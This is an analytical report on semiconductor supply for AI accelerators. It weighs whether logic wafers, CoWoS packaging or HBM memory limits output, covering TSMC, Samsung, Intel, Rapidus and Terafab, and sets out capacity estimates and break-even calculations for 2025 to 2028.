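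Musk's companies have designed chips but have never run a leading-edge fab. In October, TSMC publicly acknowledged talks about Terafab for the first time, as Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab*. According to 张's transcript, Wei said the two sides were exploring whether TSMC could use Terafab's capacity. He was open to different forms of cooperation, but said that TSMC had to operate the fab. *Taiwan Semiconductor Wants In on SpaceX's Terafab* (Duprey, 2026) calls this his one firm condition. TSMC had also sent a team to assess Texas as a site for its own expansion.

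At the start of November, *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen* (Seyfferth, 2026) relayed a DigiTimes report that Musk was softening his position and might let TSMC build and run the plant. Neither side has announced an agreement. One possible model is TSMC's fab in Dresden, which TSMC runs and in which it holds a 70% stake. Bosch, Infineon and NXP, all TSMC customers, own the rest.

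If TSMC runs Terafab, the plant adds wafers but not a second supplier. It would use TSMC's process, so moving existing designs there would take much less work than moving them to another company's process. Musk's companies would pay for part of the capacity and carry part of the risk of idle production lines, which has made TSMC cautious. TSMC would still have to provide engineers and machines that it might otherwise have used for its own fabs in Arizona, so part of Terafab's output could replace wafers that TSMC was going to make anyway.

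In either case, Terafab is unlikely to supply any meaningful number of wafers before 2029. By Wei's general schedule, a fab begun at the end of 2026 would be ready between late 2028 and late 2029 and would then need one or two more years to reach full output. A newcomer developing its own process would take longer.

Rapidus is further along but smaller. The Japanese government and several large Japanese companies set it up in 2022 to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido, using technology from IBM. It produced its first prototype transistors in 2025 and plans volume production in the fiscal year that begins in April 2027. Rapidus has never manufactured chips in volume, and it aims to offer fast turnaround to a range of customers rather than very large volumes. It might supply a few small AI designs in 2028, but it would not have enough capacity for a product on the scale of Rubin.

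### How many wafers this adds

None of these companies publishes its future leading-edge capacity, so the table is based on assumptions. For each supplier, it shows the average number of wafers a month at 3 nm and below, and how many of those could be used for data-centre AI chips designed by other companies, including accelerators, CPUs and network chips.

| Supplier | All wafers, 2027 | For outside AI chips, 2027 | All wafers, 2028 | For outside AI chips, 2028 |
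|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 25,000–40,000 | 0–4,000 | 40,000–70,000 | 4,000–28,000 |
| Intel | 30,000–40,000 | 0–4,000 | 40,000–60,000 | 2,000–15,000 |
| Rapidus | 0–2,000 | 0 | 5,000–15,000 | 0–2,000 |
| Terafab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 55,000–82,000 | 0–8,000 | 85,000–145,000 | 6,000–45,000 |

In the table, outside AI chips get at most a tenth of Samsung's and Intel's capacity in 2027, because the only signed leading-edge customers are Tesla, whose chips are mainly for cars, and companies whose products are unknown or small. In 2028 the shares are 10 to 40% at Samsung and 5 to 25% at Intel. The upper ends require that at least one large accelerator or server CPU is already well into physical design at each company, that Taylor ramps up smoothly, and that Intel expands 18A faster than demand for its own processors grows. These conditions could all be met, but that would be surprising.

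The wafers that TSMC's rivals could supply for outside customers' AI chips equal at most 8% of the roughly 100,000 a month that TSMC would add in 2027, and between 3% and 22% of the roughly 200,000 a month it would have added by the end of 2028. A fairer comparison for 2027 excludes TSMC's phone wafers. SemiAnalysis's breakdown of N3 use implies that AI chips will gain about 78,000 N3 wafers a month that year, and the rivals could add at most a tenth of that.

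Yield would reduce the contribution further, so a count of wafers can exaggerate what a second source adds. Suppose the rivals supplied 45,000 wafers a month in 2028 with the defect density implied by a 70% yield on small dies. Those wafers would produce as many good dies as 13,000 TSMC wafers if each die were 800 square millimetres, or about 35,000 TSMC wafers if each were 100 square millimetres. These figures are cautious, because both processes should improve by then.

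### Whether the shortage will create real second sources

Customers have looked for an alternative to TSMC for years and mostly stayed, but they now have a stronger reason to leave. In earlier shortages, a company that began moving its design could expect TSMC to have spare capacity by the time it finished. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, now expects demand to remain very strong until 2029 or 2030, though he allowed for a dip along the way. A company that finishes moving a design to Samsung or Intel in 2029 might therefore still find TSMC unable to meet demand.

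Customers may also be ready to pay for capacity in advance. *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* (Shilov, 2026) reported on 4 December that some were considering equity stakes in Intel to secure future production, and that prepayments were also possible. Intel said it did not need to raise money, but it plans to spend substantially more on new capacity. Such commitments would help with an old problem, which is that Intel can't justify a fab without customers, who won't sign until it has a fab and a proven process. In 2025 Intel warned that it might drop 14A if no major customer wanted it. A year later it committed to volume production, so customers can now plan products around the node.

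The first large customer would also make the move cheaper for later ones. Suppliers would have a reason to adapt their HBM and link circuits to the process, and the foundry would learn how to make large dies. Samsung may be close to this point with Tesla. If AI5 yields well at Taylor, Broadcom or Google can judge the process by a chip half the size of their own and rely less on Samsung's promises.

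The main argument against relying on Samsung and Intel is their scale. TSMC adds more leading-edge capacity in a year than the two together are likely to have in 2027, and both need much of theirs for their own chips. Rißka argues that neither can relieve the shortage for years, because Samsung missed its chance to expand and Intel postponed its expansion. At TSMC's June shareholders' meeting, Wei was asked about Korean predictions that Samsung could catch up within ten years. He replied "Dream on" and said people had made the same forecast ten and twenty years earlier. Wei is hardly neutral, but those earlier forecasts were wrong.

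In October Wei said that more customers were taking part in the development of A14, TSMC's next node, than had taken part in N2's at the same stage. These may be the same companies that are evaluating Intel's 14A. A large designer has the resources to study both, but if it has engineers for only one physical design, TSMC's record makes A14 the safer choice. Some designers may also worry about losing favour with TSMC while its wafers are scarce.

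The sceptics are very probably right about 2027 and 2028, since even a customer that signed today would get few chips by the end of 2028. After that, the outcome depends on how long chip designers expect the shortage to last. If they believe TSMC's planned fabs will be enough, they have little reason to pay for a second design that reaches volume in 2029, so the fabs may protect TSMC's position even before they start production.

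## Whether wafers, packaging or memory was tightest in 2025 and 2026

Extra wafers from Samsung, Intel or TSMC produce more accelerators only when wafer supply is what limits production. In 2025 the main limit was packaging, probably together with HBM, rather than wafers. The evidence for 2026 is mixed. SemiAnalysis named wafers as the limit in March, TSMC's chief executive named packaging in July, and both were short by September. N3 wafers may have limited the newest accelerators while packaging limited the total number, which would fit most of this evidence.

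### How Epoch AI measured 2025

Epoch AI estimated the share of the world supply of each input that four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used for chips produced in 2025. It started from the number of chips each company sold, which it had inferred mostly from revenue and average prices. For Nvidia and AMD, it added the inputs used in any inventory growth, assuming that half of their part-finished goods were bare logic dies and half already had memory and packaging. It made no inventory adjustment for Google and Amazon, so it probably understates their use slightly.

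These volumes were then converted into demand for wafers and HBM using die sizes, yields and memory per chip. The supply figures for each input came from a different kind of source.

| Input | Basis for the supply estimate | Time before shipment | Supply for 2025 chips | Four designers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3 to 5 nm | TSMC's revenue by node and estimated wafer prices | 16 weeks | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% |
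| CoWoS | Year-end capacity figures from SemiWiki and TrendForce | 8 weeks | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% |
| HBM | Micron's estimates of the size of the market | 8 weeks | $31.6 billion | over 90% |

Many of these quantities, such as yields and wafer prices, are uncertain, so Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run draws a value for every uncertain quantity from a range with one most likely value, then calculates the shares. Epoch AI published the median of the runs and a range that covers 90% of them. That range may be too narrow if several estimates are wrong in the same direction, because the simulation draws each value independently.

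TSMC's revenue provides a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate. On its January 2026 call, TSMC said that AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue, or about $21 billion to $23 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $20.6 billion, excluding HBM, of which $7.0 billion was for logic. The two figures agree well, since TSMC's also covers smaller designers. If the four designers had used twice as much logic, the total would have been almost $28 billion, which is too high to fit TSMC's figure unless Epoch AI also greatly overestimated packaging costs.

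### What a 12% share shows

Epoch AI concludes that packaging and HBM were the main bottlenecks in 2025. The inference is sound for packaging, because the supply figure is an estimate of capacity, so a share above 90% means that the CoWoS lines were nearly full. In contrast, seven-eighths of the advanced logic wafers went to other products.

Those other wafers were already in use. VectorShift's summary of TSMC's October 2025 call lists capacity as very tight in both wafer production and advanced packaging. If packaging and HBM supply had doubled, the four designers would have needed another 12% of the logic wafers, and everyone else would have had to give up about a seventh of theirs. TSMC could probably have reallocated much of that over a year or so, but phone and PC companies would have objected.

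The HBM share is weaker evidence. HBM is used almost only in accelerators, and Epoch AI measured its supply by sales, so the four largest accelerator designers would have bought most of the HBM sold even if the memory makers had been struggling to find customers.

The answer also depends on whether "memory" means HBM alone or all DRAM. HBM is made from DRAM wafers, which memory makers can also use for phones and servers. Figures from Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM accounts for about 9% of DRAM demand in 2026, measured in bits. Each bit of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM, so HBM uses about a quarter of DRAM wafers. If all DRAM counts, memory, like logic, has plenty of capacity that could be taken from other users, though memory makers would need more equipment for stacking the dies and would have to want to switch.

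Growth rates support Epoch AI's conclusion about HBM a little better. Micron put the HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Over the same period, average CoWoS capacity rose from about 26,000 wafers a month to 54,000. Both roughly doubled, so neither can have grown much faster than the other, although higher prices may explain part of the growth in HBM sales.

The study's main weakness on logic is that it counts 3 nm and 5 nm wafers together. TrendForce estimated that AI used 5% of 3 nm capacity in 2025. If 3 nm wafers were a third of Epoch AI's total, the four designers used roughly 15% of the 5 nm wafers. Accelerators were far from filling either node. But Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Trainium3 all need N3, and SemiAnalysis expected AI to take just under 60% of that node in 2026. The 12% share is therefore weak evidence of whether wafers could limit accelerators a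 year later.

### What TSMC and others said in 2026

Later on the January call where Wei described TSMC's silicon as a bottleneck, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked how many gigawatts of data centres TSMC's growth forecast would support. Wei answered more specifically that "still the bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption". In both remarks he compared chips with electricity, so neither shows whether wafers were tighter than packaging or memory. Wei had also just announced a much larger capital budget, and a shortage of wafers helped him justify it to investors.

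Chiam and colleagues compared the three constraints directly in March. They called wafer production "the dominant bottleneck", said CoWoS packaging was still limited but easing, and expected memory to be the next constraint. They argued that N3 was full and lacked cleanroom space, whereas customers short of CoWoS could turn to other packaging companies. Their ranking relies on SemiAnalysis's own supply-chain models, which it sells, so outsiders can check the reasoning more easily than the numbers.

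On TSMC's April call, a JPMorgan analyst said customers were still describing wafers as the biggest constraint. TSMC's head of investor relations rephrased the question as one about "more chip supply", and Wei answered by describing the new N3 fabs, without disputing the analyst's premise. The analyst's claim is second-hand, and the customers want TSMC to build more fabs, but they are also best placed to know what is limiting the supply of their products.

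In June Wei told reporters, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck." According to Wang, Wei added that restrictions were everywhere and listed memory, packaging, testing, cooling and power among the AI industry's needs, but he did not rank them.

Wei was clearest on TSMC's July call, when he was asked about competition from Intel's packaging. He said TSMC's own packaging capacity was so tight that "now it limits my customers' growth", and he welcomed Intel's technology because it would let customers package more of TSMC's wafers. Later he said packaging was still short and "the gap is bigger", without saying what it was bigger than. He also said testers, the machines that check chips, were short because some new products need more testing. TSMC was having to spend more on testers.

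On the same call, Wei described the gap between supply and demand at 3 nm and below as very big. He started to say it was bigger than something else, but stopped because he did not want to comment on memory.

According to Chen, 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity were all short by mid-September, and TSMC was changing its allocations partly because of changes in how customers obtained wafers and packaging. Packaging was still tight enough in October for TSMC to seek outside help, apparently from the American foundry GlobalFoundries, judging by 三立新聞網's *台積電Q3營收再創佳績 CoWoS再找「這家」當幫手！* (2026). But in December the news was again mostly about wafers. Broadcom wanted more of them from TSMC, and Amazon and Google were reportedly considering Samsung because TSMC was short of 2 nm capacity.

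### Whether Wei contradicted himself in July

Wei's two July statements can both be true. The gap for each input is the difference between its supply and demand, but output is limited by whichever input is in shortest supply. If customers want 150 accelerators but there are only enough wafers for 105 and enough packaging for 100, both gaps are very big, and packaging is the limit. Adding 10% to packaging capacity would raise output by only 5%, because wafers would then become the limit.

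N3 wafers can also limit the number of Rubins while packaging limits the total number of accelerators. Blackwell and Rubin both need CoWoS packaging, but only Rubin needs N3 wafers. In the invented example below, Nvidia has enough N3 wafers for 40 Rubins, enough N5 wafers for 80 Blackwells and enough packaging for 100 accelerators of either kind. It makes as many Rubins as it can and uses the remaining packaging for Blackwells. The last column uses Nvidia's dense 4-bit ratings of 35 petaflops for Rubin and 15 for the B300.

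| Case | Rubins | Blackwells | All accelerators | 4-bit petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 60 | 100 | 2,300 |
| N3 wafers for 10 more Rubins | 50 | 50 | 100 | 2,500 |
| Packaging for 10 more accelerators | 40 | 70 | 110 | 2,450 |

Packaging is the limit in this example, because only more packaging raises the number of accelerators. But more N3 wafers add slightly more computing, because Nvidia can make Rubins in place of Blackwells. A customer waiting for Rubins would blame wafers, while TSMC's packaging managers would blame packaging. The example is simplified, since real packages differ in size and Google and Amazon have no Blackwells to make instead, but Nvidia did make both products throughout 2026.

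The limiting input can also differ between customers. Nvidia secured large amounts of N3 wafers, packaging and memory early, while Google was slower to secure critical components. A chip designer short of one input can be held back even when supply across the industry is balanced. Wei spoke of his customers' growth in general, so his remark does not show that packaging limited every one of them.

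### Why the limit could move within a year

If TSMC matches its CoWoS packaging capacity to its supply of N3 wafers, both stages can support about the same accelerator output, and small unexpected changes determine which one limits it.

An unexpected rise in logic yield can cause a packaging shortage. If a wafer gives nine Rubins early in production and 15 once the process matures, the same number of wafers needs two-thirds more packaging. Reassigning wafers from phone companies to accelerators also raises packaging demand, because accelerators use CoWoS and phone processors don't.

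The timing of the increase in N3 capacity may explain why the complaints changed between spring and July. Capacity rose sharply in the first half of 2026, but wafers spend months in the fab, so most of the increase would have reached the packaging lines from about July. TSMC's revenue from N3 wafers rose by 28% between the second and third quarters. A packaging shortage was most likely during this period, though this evidence doesn't prove that there was one.

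Packages are also getting larger. In October TSMC was producing packages five times the reticle limit, according to 张's transcript. By area, a CoWoS wafer fits at most 16 packages of that size, compared with 20 at four times the limit, before losses at the edge. As packages get larger, their number therefore grows more slowly than the number of CoWoS wafers.

In July Wei said that TSMC buys more tools for whichever stage is the bottleneck, which is sometimes wafer production and sometimes packaging. TSMC can fix a packaging shortage sooner than a wafer shortage because it can expand packaging much faster. According to estimates used by Epoch AI, CoWoS capacity grew almost fivefold, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. A new fab takes two or three years just to build. This difference in speed is the best argument for the SemiAnalysis verdict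 over periods longer than a few months.

In January 2026 TSMC's finance chief expected advanced packaging to make up a low-teens percentage of that year's revenue, up from slightly over 10% in 2025 and about 8% in 2024. With total 2026 revenue now forecast at about $176 billion, that share would be roughly $19 billion to $25 billion, compared with a little over $12 billion in 2025. Wei complained in July, during this expansion, so demand for packaging must have been growing at least as fast.

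Wei also had a reason to describe the shortage as he did. An analyst had just suggested that Intel was gaining ground in packaging, and it suited Wei to present this as a relief for TSMC. When another analyst raised the same threat in April, Wei had said "we don't leave any business on the table." Either packaging had become much tighter in three months or TSMC had changed its message. Still, the July remark is more credible than a general statement that everything is tight, because it is awkward for a chief executive to admit that his own company is holding back its customers.

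### Packaging outside TSMC

Customers had two main ways to package TSMC's dies elsewhere. The first was to use companies that package and test chips for others, such as Taiwan's ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor in the United States. TSMC had already outsourced some CoWoS work to them. Chiam and colleagues also report that Nvidia used Amkor to package H200s for China after news that it would get export licences.

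The second was Intel's EMIB. CoWoS places all the dies on a large interposer, whereas EMIB puts small silicon bridges into the substrate only where two dies need a dense connection. EMIB suits very large packages because it doesn't need an interposer as large as the package. EMIB-T adds vertical connections through the bridges. Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU were adopting EMIB to different degrees by March, and in November Microsoft agreed to use it for its own chips.

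Packaging by Intel or Amkor adds to packaging capacity (P in the minimum formula) but leaves wafer supply (W) unchanged. In the example with Rubins and Blackwells, there are enough wafers for 120 accelerators and TSMC can package 100. Outside capacity for another 20 would raise output by 20%. Wafers would then be the limit, and any further packaging capacity would go unused unless TSMC made more wafers.

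TSMC benefits when customers have Intel package TSMC wafers, because it earns far more from wafers than from packaging. On the July call, an analyst feared that customers might start with Intel's packaging and later move their wafers there too. Wei replied that making wafers and packaging chips are separate businesses, and that Intel's packaging would help TSMC sell wafers. He pointed out that ASE has packaged chips for years without becoming a rival in wafers. Unlike ASE, Intel also runs a foundry, but a customer still has to redesign a chip to use Intel's process.

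Some kinds of outside packaging help sooner than others. A company that already runs steps of the CoWoS process can take on an existing product, as Amkor did with the H200. EMIB is little use for a product already in production with CoWoS, because the designer has to plan the package around EMIB and test the result. In October Wei said he believed that no other company was producing packages five times the reticle limit. If he was right, the largest designs could be packaged only at TSMC. When an analyst asked whether TSMC would take over the work if a rival failed to deliver, Wei did not answer directly but said that getting customers' products to market came first.

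### Memory as the third candidate

Accelerator designers needed more HBM in 2026 even if they shipped no more accelerators than before. Chiam and colleagues report that Rubin and the later version of Blackwell carry 50% more HBM than the original Blackwell, and that Google and Amazon were moving from stacks of 8 memory dies to stacks of 12. HBM4, which Rubin uses, also takes nearly a third more wafer area per bit than the previous generation. One Rubin therefore needs about twice as much DRAM wafer capacity for its HBM as one original Blackwell.

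Some working HBM4 stacks were too slow for Nvidia's Rubin. Nvidia wanted each data connection to run at about 11 gigabits per second, and memory makers had difficulty reaching that speed at an acceptable yield. In March, SK Hynix and Samsung were closer to doing so than Micron. Slower stacks could go to other buyers, but not into Rubins running at the speed Nvidia wanted. A total for HBM supply can therefore hide a shortage of one grade, just as a total for 3 to 5 nm wafers can hide a shortage at N3.

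The CPUs in Nvidia's Rubin racks also need memory. Each Vera CPU has 1,536 GB of ordinary DRAM, three times as much as its predecessor, Grace. The 36 CPUs in a rack hold about 55 terabytes, compared with 21 terabytes of HBM on the 72 GPUs. Because HBM uses more wafer area per gigabyte, the CPUs' memory adds only about two-thirds to the DRAM wafers needed for the HBM. The whole rack needs about 2.3 times as many DRAM wafers as the first Blackwell rack. A shortage of ordinary DRAM could delay a server even if all its GPUs were finished.

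In March, Chiam and colleagues thought memory was not yet the tightest input but would become the limit soon after accelerator companies got more wafers. This suggests that they saw little spare HBM. Ordinary DRAM was also about as profitable as HBM, so a memory maker with spare wafers had no financial reason to use them for HBM until it negotiated its contracts for 2027.

Later in the year, the signs of a memory shortage were strong but mostly indirect, such as the slump in phone sales caused by expensive memory. On TSMC's October call, a Citi analyst asked how the company allowed for possible limits on HBM, packaging, the insulating film in package substrates, and lasers for networks.

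High phone memory prices don't show that a shortage of HBM held back accelerators. Prices would also rise if memory makers had given HBM priority and were filling those orders. They could equally mean that there was too little DRAM for all uses, including HBM. To tell which was true, an analyst would need to know whether finished logic dies were waiting for memory.

### Evidence that would identify the binding input

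Inventories and idle machines would be the clearest evidence of which input was tightest, because the other two should pile up or go unused. The table shows what would happen if the supply of one input were well below that of the other two and companies did not cut their orders for those two.

| Binding input | Logic dies waiting | CoWoS lines | HBM stacks waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | Few | Partly idle | Growing |
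| Packaging | Growing | Full | Growing |
| HBM | Growing | Partly idle | Few |

Reports that CoWoS packaging was in short supply in September are evidence against a large shortage of wafers or HBM, since either would have left packaging lines partly idle. A small shortage of either is still possible. If TSMC builds only enough CoWoS capacity to match its wafer supply, the packaging lines can be full even when wafers are the underlying limit. In that case, the number of unpackaged dies is the best remaining evidence.

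In July, Wei welcomed packaging by rivals so that customers' "frontend wafer can be put into the package". This suggests that customers had, or soon would have, wafers that TSMC could not package. His remark is the strongest public evidence that packaging was tighter than wafer production at TSMC at any point in 2026, but he did not say how many wafers were affected.

TSMC's inventory is a poor measure of how many accelerator dies are waiting to be packaged. The company attributed the second-quarter rise in its inventory mainly to N2. A large stock of these dies might not appear there at all, because wafers leave TSMC's inventory once it sells them, even if they are still unpackaged.

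Nvidia's accounts are more useful because they divide inventory into raw materials, work in progress and finished goods. Epoch AI assumes that the raw materials for AI chips are mostly HBM and that logic dies count as work in progress. If so, work in progress growing much faster than sales would suggest that dies were waiting for packaging or memory, and a jump in raw materials would suggest that memory was not the limit. The figures also cover gaming chips and dies already moving through packaging, so only a large change would be meaningful.

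Customers' spending could also help show which input was tightest. A designer who pays extra for packaging outside TSMC must have dies to package or expect them soon, and one who pays in advance for more N3 wafers must expect to find packaging and memory for them. In 2026 customers were seeking both packaging and wafers outside TSMC, which is more consistent with inputs being about equally tight than with a large shortage of one. But the packaging was for chips due within months, while a wafer order placed with Samsung or Intel would produce few chips before 2029, so these choices are better evidence of what customers expected than of which input was tightest that autumn.

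## Which input would bind from 2027 to 2030

Wafers are likely to limit accelerator output at the end of 2027 if phones and PCs still use as many leading-edge wafers as they do now. If that use falls by half, wafer supply and packaging capacity would allow about the same accelerator output, and high-bandwidth memory would be the more likely limit. Which input is the limit depends mostly on how many logic wafers it takes to fill one CoWoS wafer, and estimates of that number differ by a factor of more than two.

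### Logic wafers for each CoWoS wafer

The number of logic wafers needed to fill one CoWoS wafer is

R = n × d / g

Here n is the number of packages per CoWoS wafer, d is the number of compute dies per package, and g is the number of good dies per logic wafer. Packaging losses cancel out because a failed package wastes both its dies and its share of the CoWoS wafer.

Nvidia discloses that Rubin has two compute dies, but not the size of its interposer. The abandoned four-die version would have covered 7.5 to 8 times the reticle limit, so about four times is a reasonable assumption for two dies. A square of that area is 59 mm across. Because the saw cuts in straight lines, packages must line up in rows and columns. A four-by-four grid without its corners fits 12 packages on a wafer. With 32 good dies per logic wafer, the middle estimate used earlier, R is 12 × 2 / 32, or 0.75.

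Published figures suggest slightly fewer packages per wafer. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of 595,000 CoWoS wafers for 5.4 million Nvidia chips, or about nine chips per wafer. The figure for GPUs alone is probably higher, because some of the wafers were for other products, such as the Vera CPU.

According to 张, Wei said on the October call that TSMC makes packages five times the reticle limit and is developing versions nine and 14 times the limit. The table assumes that the number of compute dies grows roughly in proportion to the package's area.

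| Package size, in reticles | Packages per CoWoS wafer | Compute dies per package | Logic wafers per CoWoS wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Rubin, assumed) | 12 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 0.63 |
| 14 | 3 | 7 | 0.66 |

Larger packages barely change the ratio, because each one holds more compute dies but nearly proportionally fewer fit on a wafer. They also waste more space at the wafer's edge, which makes packaging slightly scarcer relative to logic. This waste grows in jumps. A wafer can just fit twelve square packages of five reticles each, but only nine of 5.5 reticles. Three 14-reticle packages fit only if they are oblong, since a wafer holds just two square ones in a straight grid.

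Stacking dies would change the ratio much more, because a second layer adds logic without making the package wider. If Nvidia put two layers of leading-edge dies in a package of Rubin's size, R would double to 1.5. Nvidia plans to stack dies in Feynman.

### Adding the rest of the system

The CPUs, switches and network chips in a Rubin rack also use 3 nm wafers. If we include them, one wafer supplies nine or ten Rubins. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reported a CoWoS yield of 98% in May. At that yield and just under ten Rubins per logic wafer, each CoWoS wafer needs about 1.2 logic wafers. SemiAnalysis's lower figure of six and a half Rubins per logic wafer raises this ratio, R, to 1.8.

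Google's TPUs need fewer supporting chips. SemiAnalysis's figures imply about 14 TPU v7s per logic wafer, so R would be about 0.84 if TPU packages are the same size as Rubin's. If two-thirds of accelerators resemble Rubin and one-third resemble TPUs, the average is about 1.1, which is the central value used below.

### How much packaging is planned

TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS capacity, but reports based on its suppliers are fairly consistent. 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), relaying DigiTimes, put capacity at 70,000 wafers a month in 2025 and over 130,000 at the end of 2026. Suppliers regarded TSMC's 2027 target of about 200,000 as a minimum, and optimists expected 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year. In November, 三立新聞網's *2027年晶圓、封裝還會旺？* (2026) gave a brokerage forecast of 220,000 by year-end. 高 (2026) reported 260,000 for the end of 2028 in *AI封裝需求爆棚！台積電CoWoS產能傳2028年翻倍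 月產能衝26萬片*, with the expansion concentrated at TSMC's AP7 site in Taiwan and in Arizona.

Forecasts of packaging capacity have tended to be too low. In June 2025 DIGITIMES expected TSMC to reach 88,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2026, about a third less than the current figure. TSMC originally targeted 110,000 for that date, according to 东方财富网. TechNews reported in July that the brokerage Mizuho had raised its 2026 forecast from 120,000 to 140,000.

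*TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reported that packaging tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive, so TSMC can revise these plans quickly. Packaging is also cheap compared with wafer production. TSMC plans to spend 70 to 80% of its 2026 capital budget on advanced nodes and 10 to 20% on packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined. At the middle of the budget range, that is $43 billion to $50 billion for advanced nodes and $6 billion to $12 billion for packaging and the items grouped with it.

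Intel and the independent packaging companies add to this. 高 cites estimates that Intel's EMIB-T will provide the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. ASE and Amkor are also expanding, but there is no comparable published figure for them. The calculation includes an assumed 17,000 to 18,000 a month from these two and smaller suppliers in 2027, and 22,000 to 23,000 in 2028.

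DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them. Other companies would package the remaining 14%, the same share as in the calculation. TSMC would make its 22.3 million packages from roughly 2.1 million CoWoS wafers, or nearly 11 per wafer, if capacity rises steadily from 130,000 to 220,000 wafers a month. The geometric estimate of 12 may therefore be a little high, which would bias the calculation towards leading-edge wafers as the limit.

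### The calculation for the end of 2027 and 2028

Packages made in December use logic wafers that entered the fab 15 to 24 weeks earlier, between mid-July and mid-September. The right comparison is therefore between year-end packaging capacity and summer wafer capacity. While both are growing, comparing December figures for both would make wafers look more plentiful than they are.

| Input | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | Status |
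|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's CoWoS wafers a month | 220,000 | 260,000 | Reported |
| Packaging elsewhere, in CoWoS wafers | 35,000 | 65,000 | Part reported, part assumed |
| Share of packages that use N5 dies | 10% | 0% | Assumed |
| N3 and N2 wafer starts that summer | 320,000 | 420,000 | Reported for 2027, assumed for 2028 |
| Of these, used by phones, PCs and others at first | 140,000 | 140,000 | Assumed |
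| Compute dies in a Rubin | 2 | 2 | Disclosed |
| Logic wafers per CoWoS wafer | 1.1 | 1.1 | Assumed |

The 320,000 combines 정's N3 and N2 figures for mid-2027. The 140,000 is the sum of 65,000 N3 wafers a month, which is what SemiAnalysis's split leaves for users outside AI in 2026, and 75,000 N2 wafers a month, which is three-quarters of a capacity of 100,000.

Packages that need N3 or N2 dies use 230,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 325,000 a month at the end of 2028. Dividing the monthly supply of N3 and N2 wafers available to AI by these figures gives a break-even value of R for each date. The supply of these wafers binds before packaging only if the true R is above that value.

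| Phones, PCs and other uses | AI wafers a month, 2027 | Break-even R, 2027 | AI wafers a month, 2028 | Break-even R, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their wafers | 180,000 | 0.78 | 280,000 | 0.86 |
| Lose half | 250,000 | 1.09 | 350,000 | 1.08 |
| Lose 90% | 306,000 | 1.33 | 406,000 | 1.25 |

With R at 1.1, wafers clearly bind if phones and PCs keep the wafers they have. Between 20 and 30% of the packaging capacity would then be idle, unless companies filled it with older products such as Blackwell. If phones and PCs lose half their wafers, the two inputs are almost exactly balanced in both years. If they lose nearly all of them, packaging binds.

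The first case is close to what SemiAnalysis expects for N3. Chiam and colleagues forecast that AI would take 86% of N3 output in 2027, or about 181,000 of 210,000 wafers a month. Phones would keep their total number of wafers by moving to N2. However, AMD's accelerators and some server CPUs will also need N2, so AI's total should be higher than 180,000. The most likely outcome for 2027 is therefore between the first and second cases, with wafers slightly or moderately tighter than packaging.

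The same method roughly reproduces the situation in 2026. Packages made in December 2026 use wafers started around August, when about 100,000 N3 wafers a month were going to AI. TSMC and outside companies can package about 150,000 CoWoS wafers a month. If half of that capacity goes to products with N5 dies, the other half can use only about 83,000 N3 wafers, so packaging is the tighter input, as Wei said in July. Wafers become the tighter input by the end of 2027 mainly because Nvidia stops making most of its GPUs on N5.

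### Assumptions that reverse the result

The middle case is so finely balanced that a change in any one of several inputs decides it.

| Change to the assumptions | Result if phones and PCs lose half |
|---|---|
| R is 0.75, counting only Rubin's compute dies | Packaging binds in both years |
| R is 1.8, from SemiAnalysis's conversion | Wafers bind in both years |
| Nine packages fit on a CoWoS wafer instead of 12 | Packaging binds in both years |
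| CoWoS reaches 260,000 a year early, at the end of 2027 | Wafers bind in 2027 |
| N3 and N2 reach only 375,000 in 2028 | Wafers bind in 2028 |
| Samsung and Intel supply another 45,000 wafers in 2028 | Packaging binds in 2028 |

The answer depends most on R. If R is 0.75, packaging would bind even if phone and PC chips kept all their current wafers, though only by a small margin in 2027. If R is 1.8, wafers would bind even if all of those wafers went to accelerators instead. Much of the difference between the two values comes from Rubin's yield and the number of supporting chips in its racks, which Nvidia and TSMC know but outsiders have to estimate.

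If TSMC sizes its packaging to match its wafer supply, as Chiam and colleagues report, its planned capacities imply that R is between about 0.8 and 1.1, unless it expects phones and PCs to lose most of their wafers. SemiAnalysis's 1.8 would mean that TSMC is building far more packaging than it can use. However, this estimate is only as reliable as the press figures, and TSMC may want some spare packaging so that finished dies never have to wait.

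DIGITIMES's forecast also suggests that Rubins use fewer wafers than SemiAnalysis estimates. The accelerators sold in 2027 use wafers started between roughly mid-2026 and mid-2027, when AI should receive about 1.7 million N3 wafers. If a quarter of the 26 million accelerators still use N5 dies, each N3 wafer has to supply nearly 12 of the rest. A mix of Rubins at just under ten per wafer and TPUs at 14 would average close to that. At SemiAnalysis's six and a half Rubins per wafer, the same mix would average only nine.

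### The memory ceiling

CoWoS packaging capacity of 255,000 wafers a month allows about 3.0 million accelerators a month at the end of 2027, and 325,000 wafers a month allows about 3.8 million at the end of 2028. Memory makers would have to increase HBM output very quickly to supply enough for that many accelerators.

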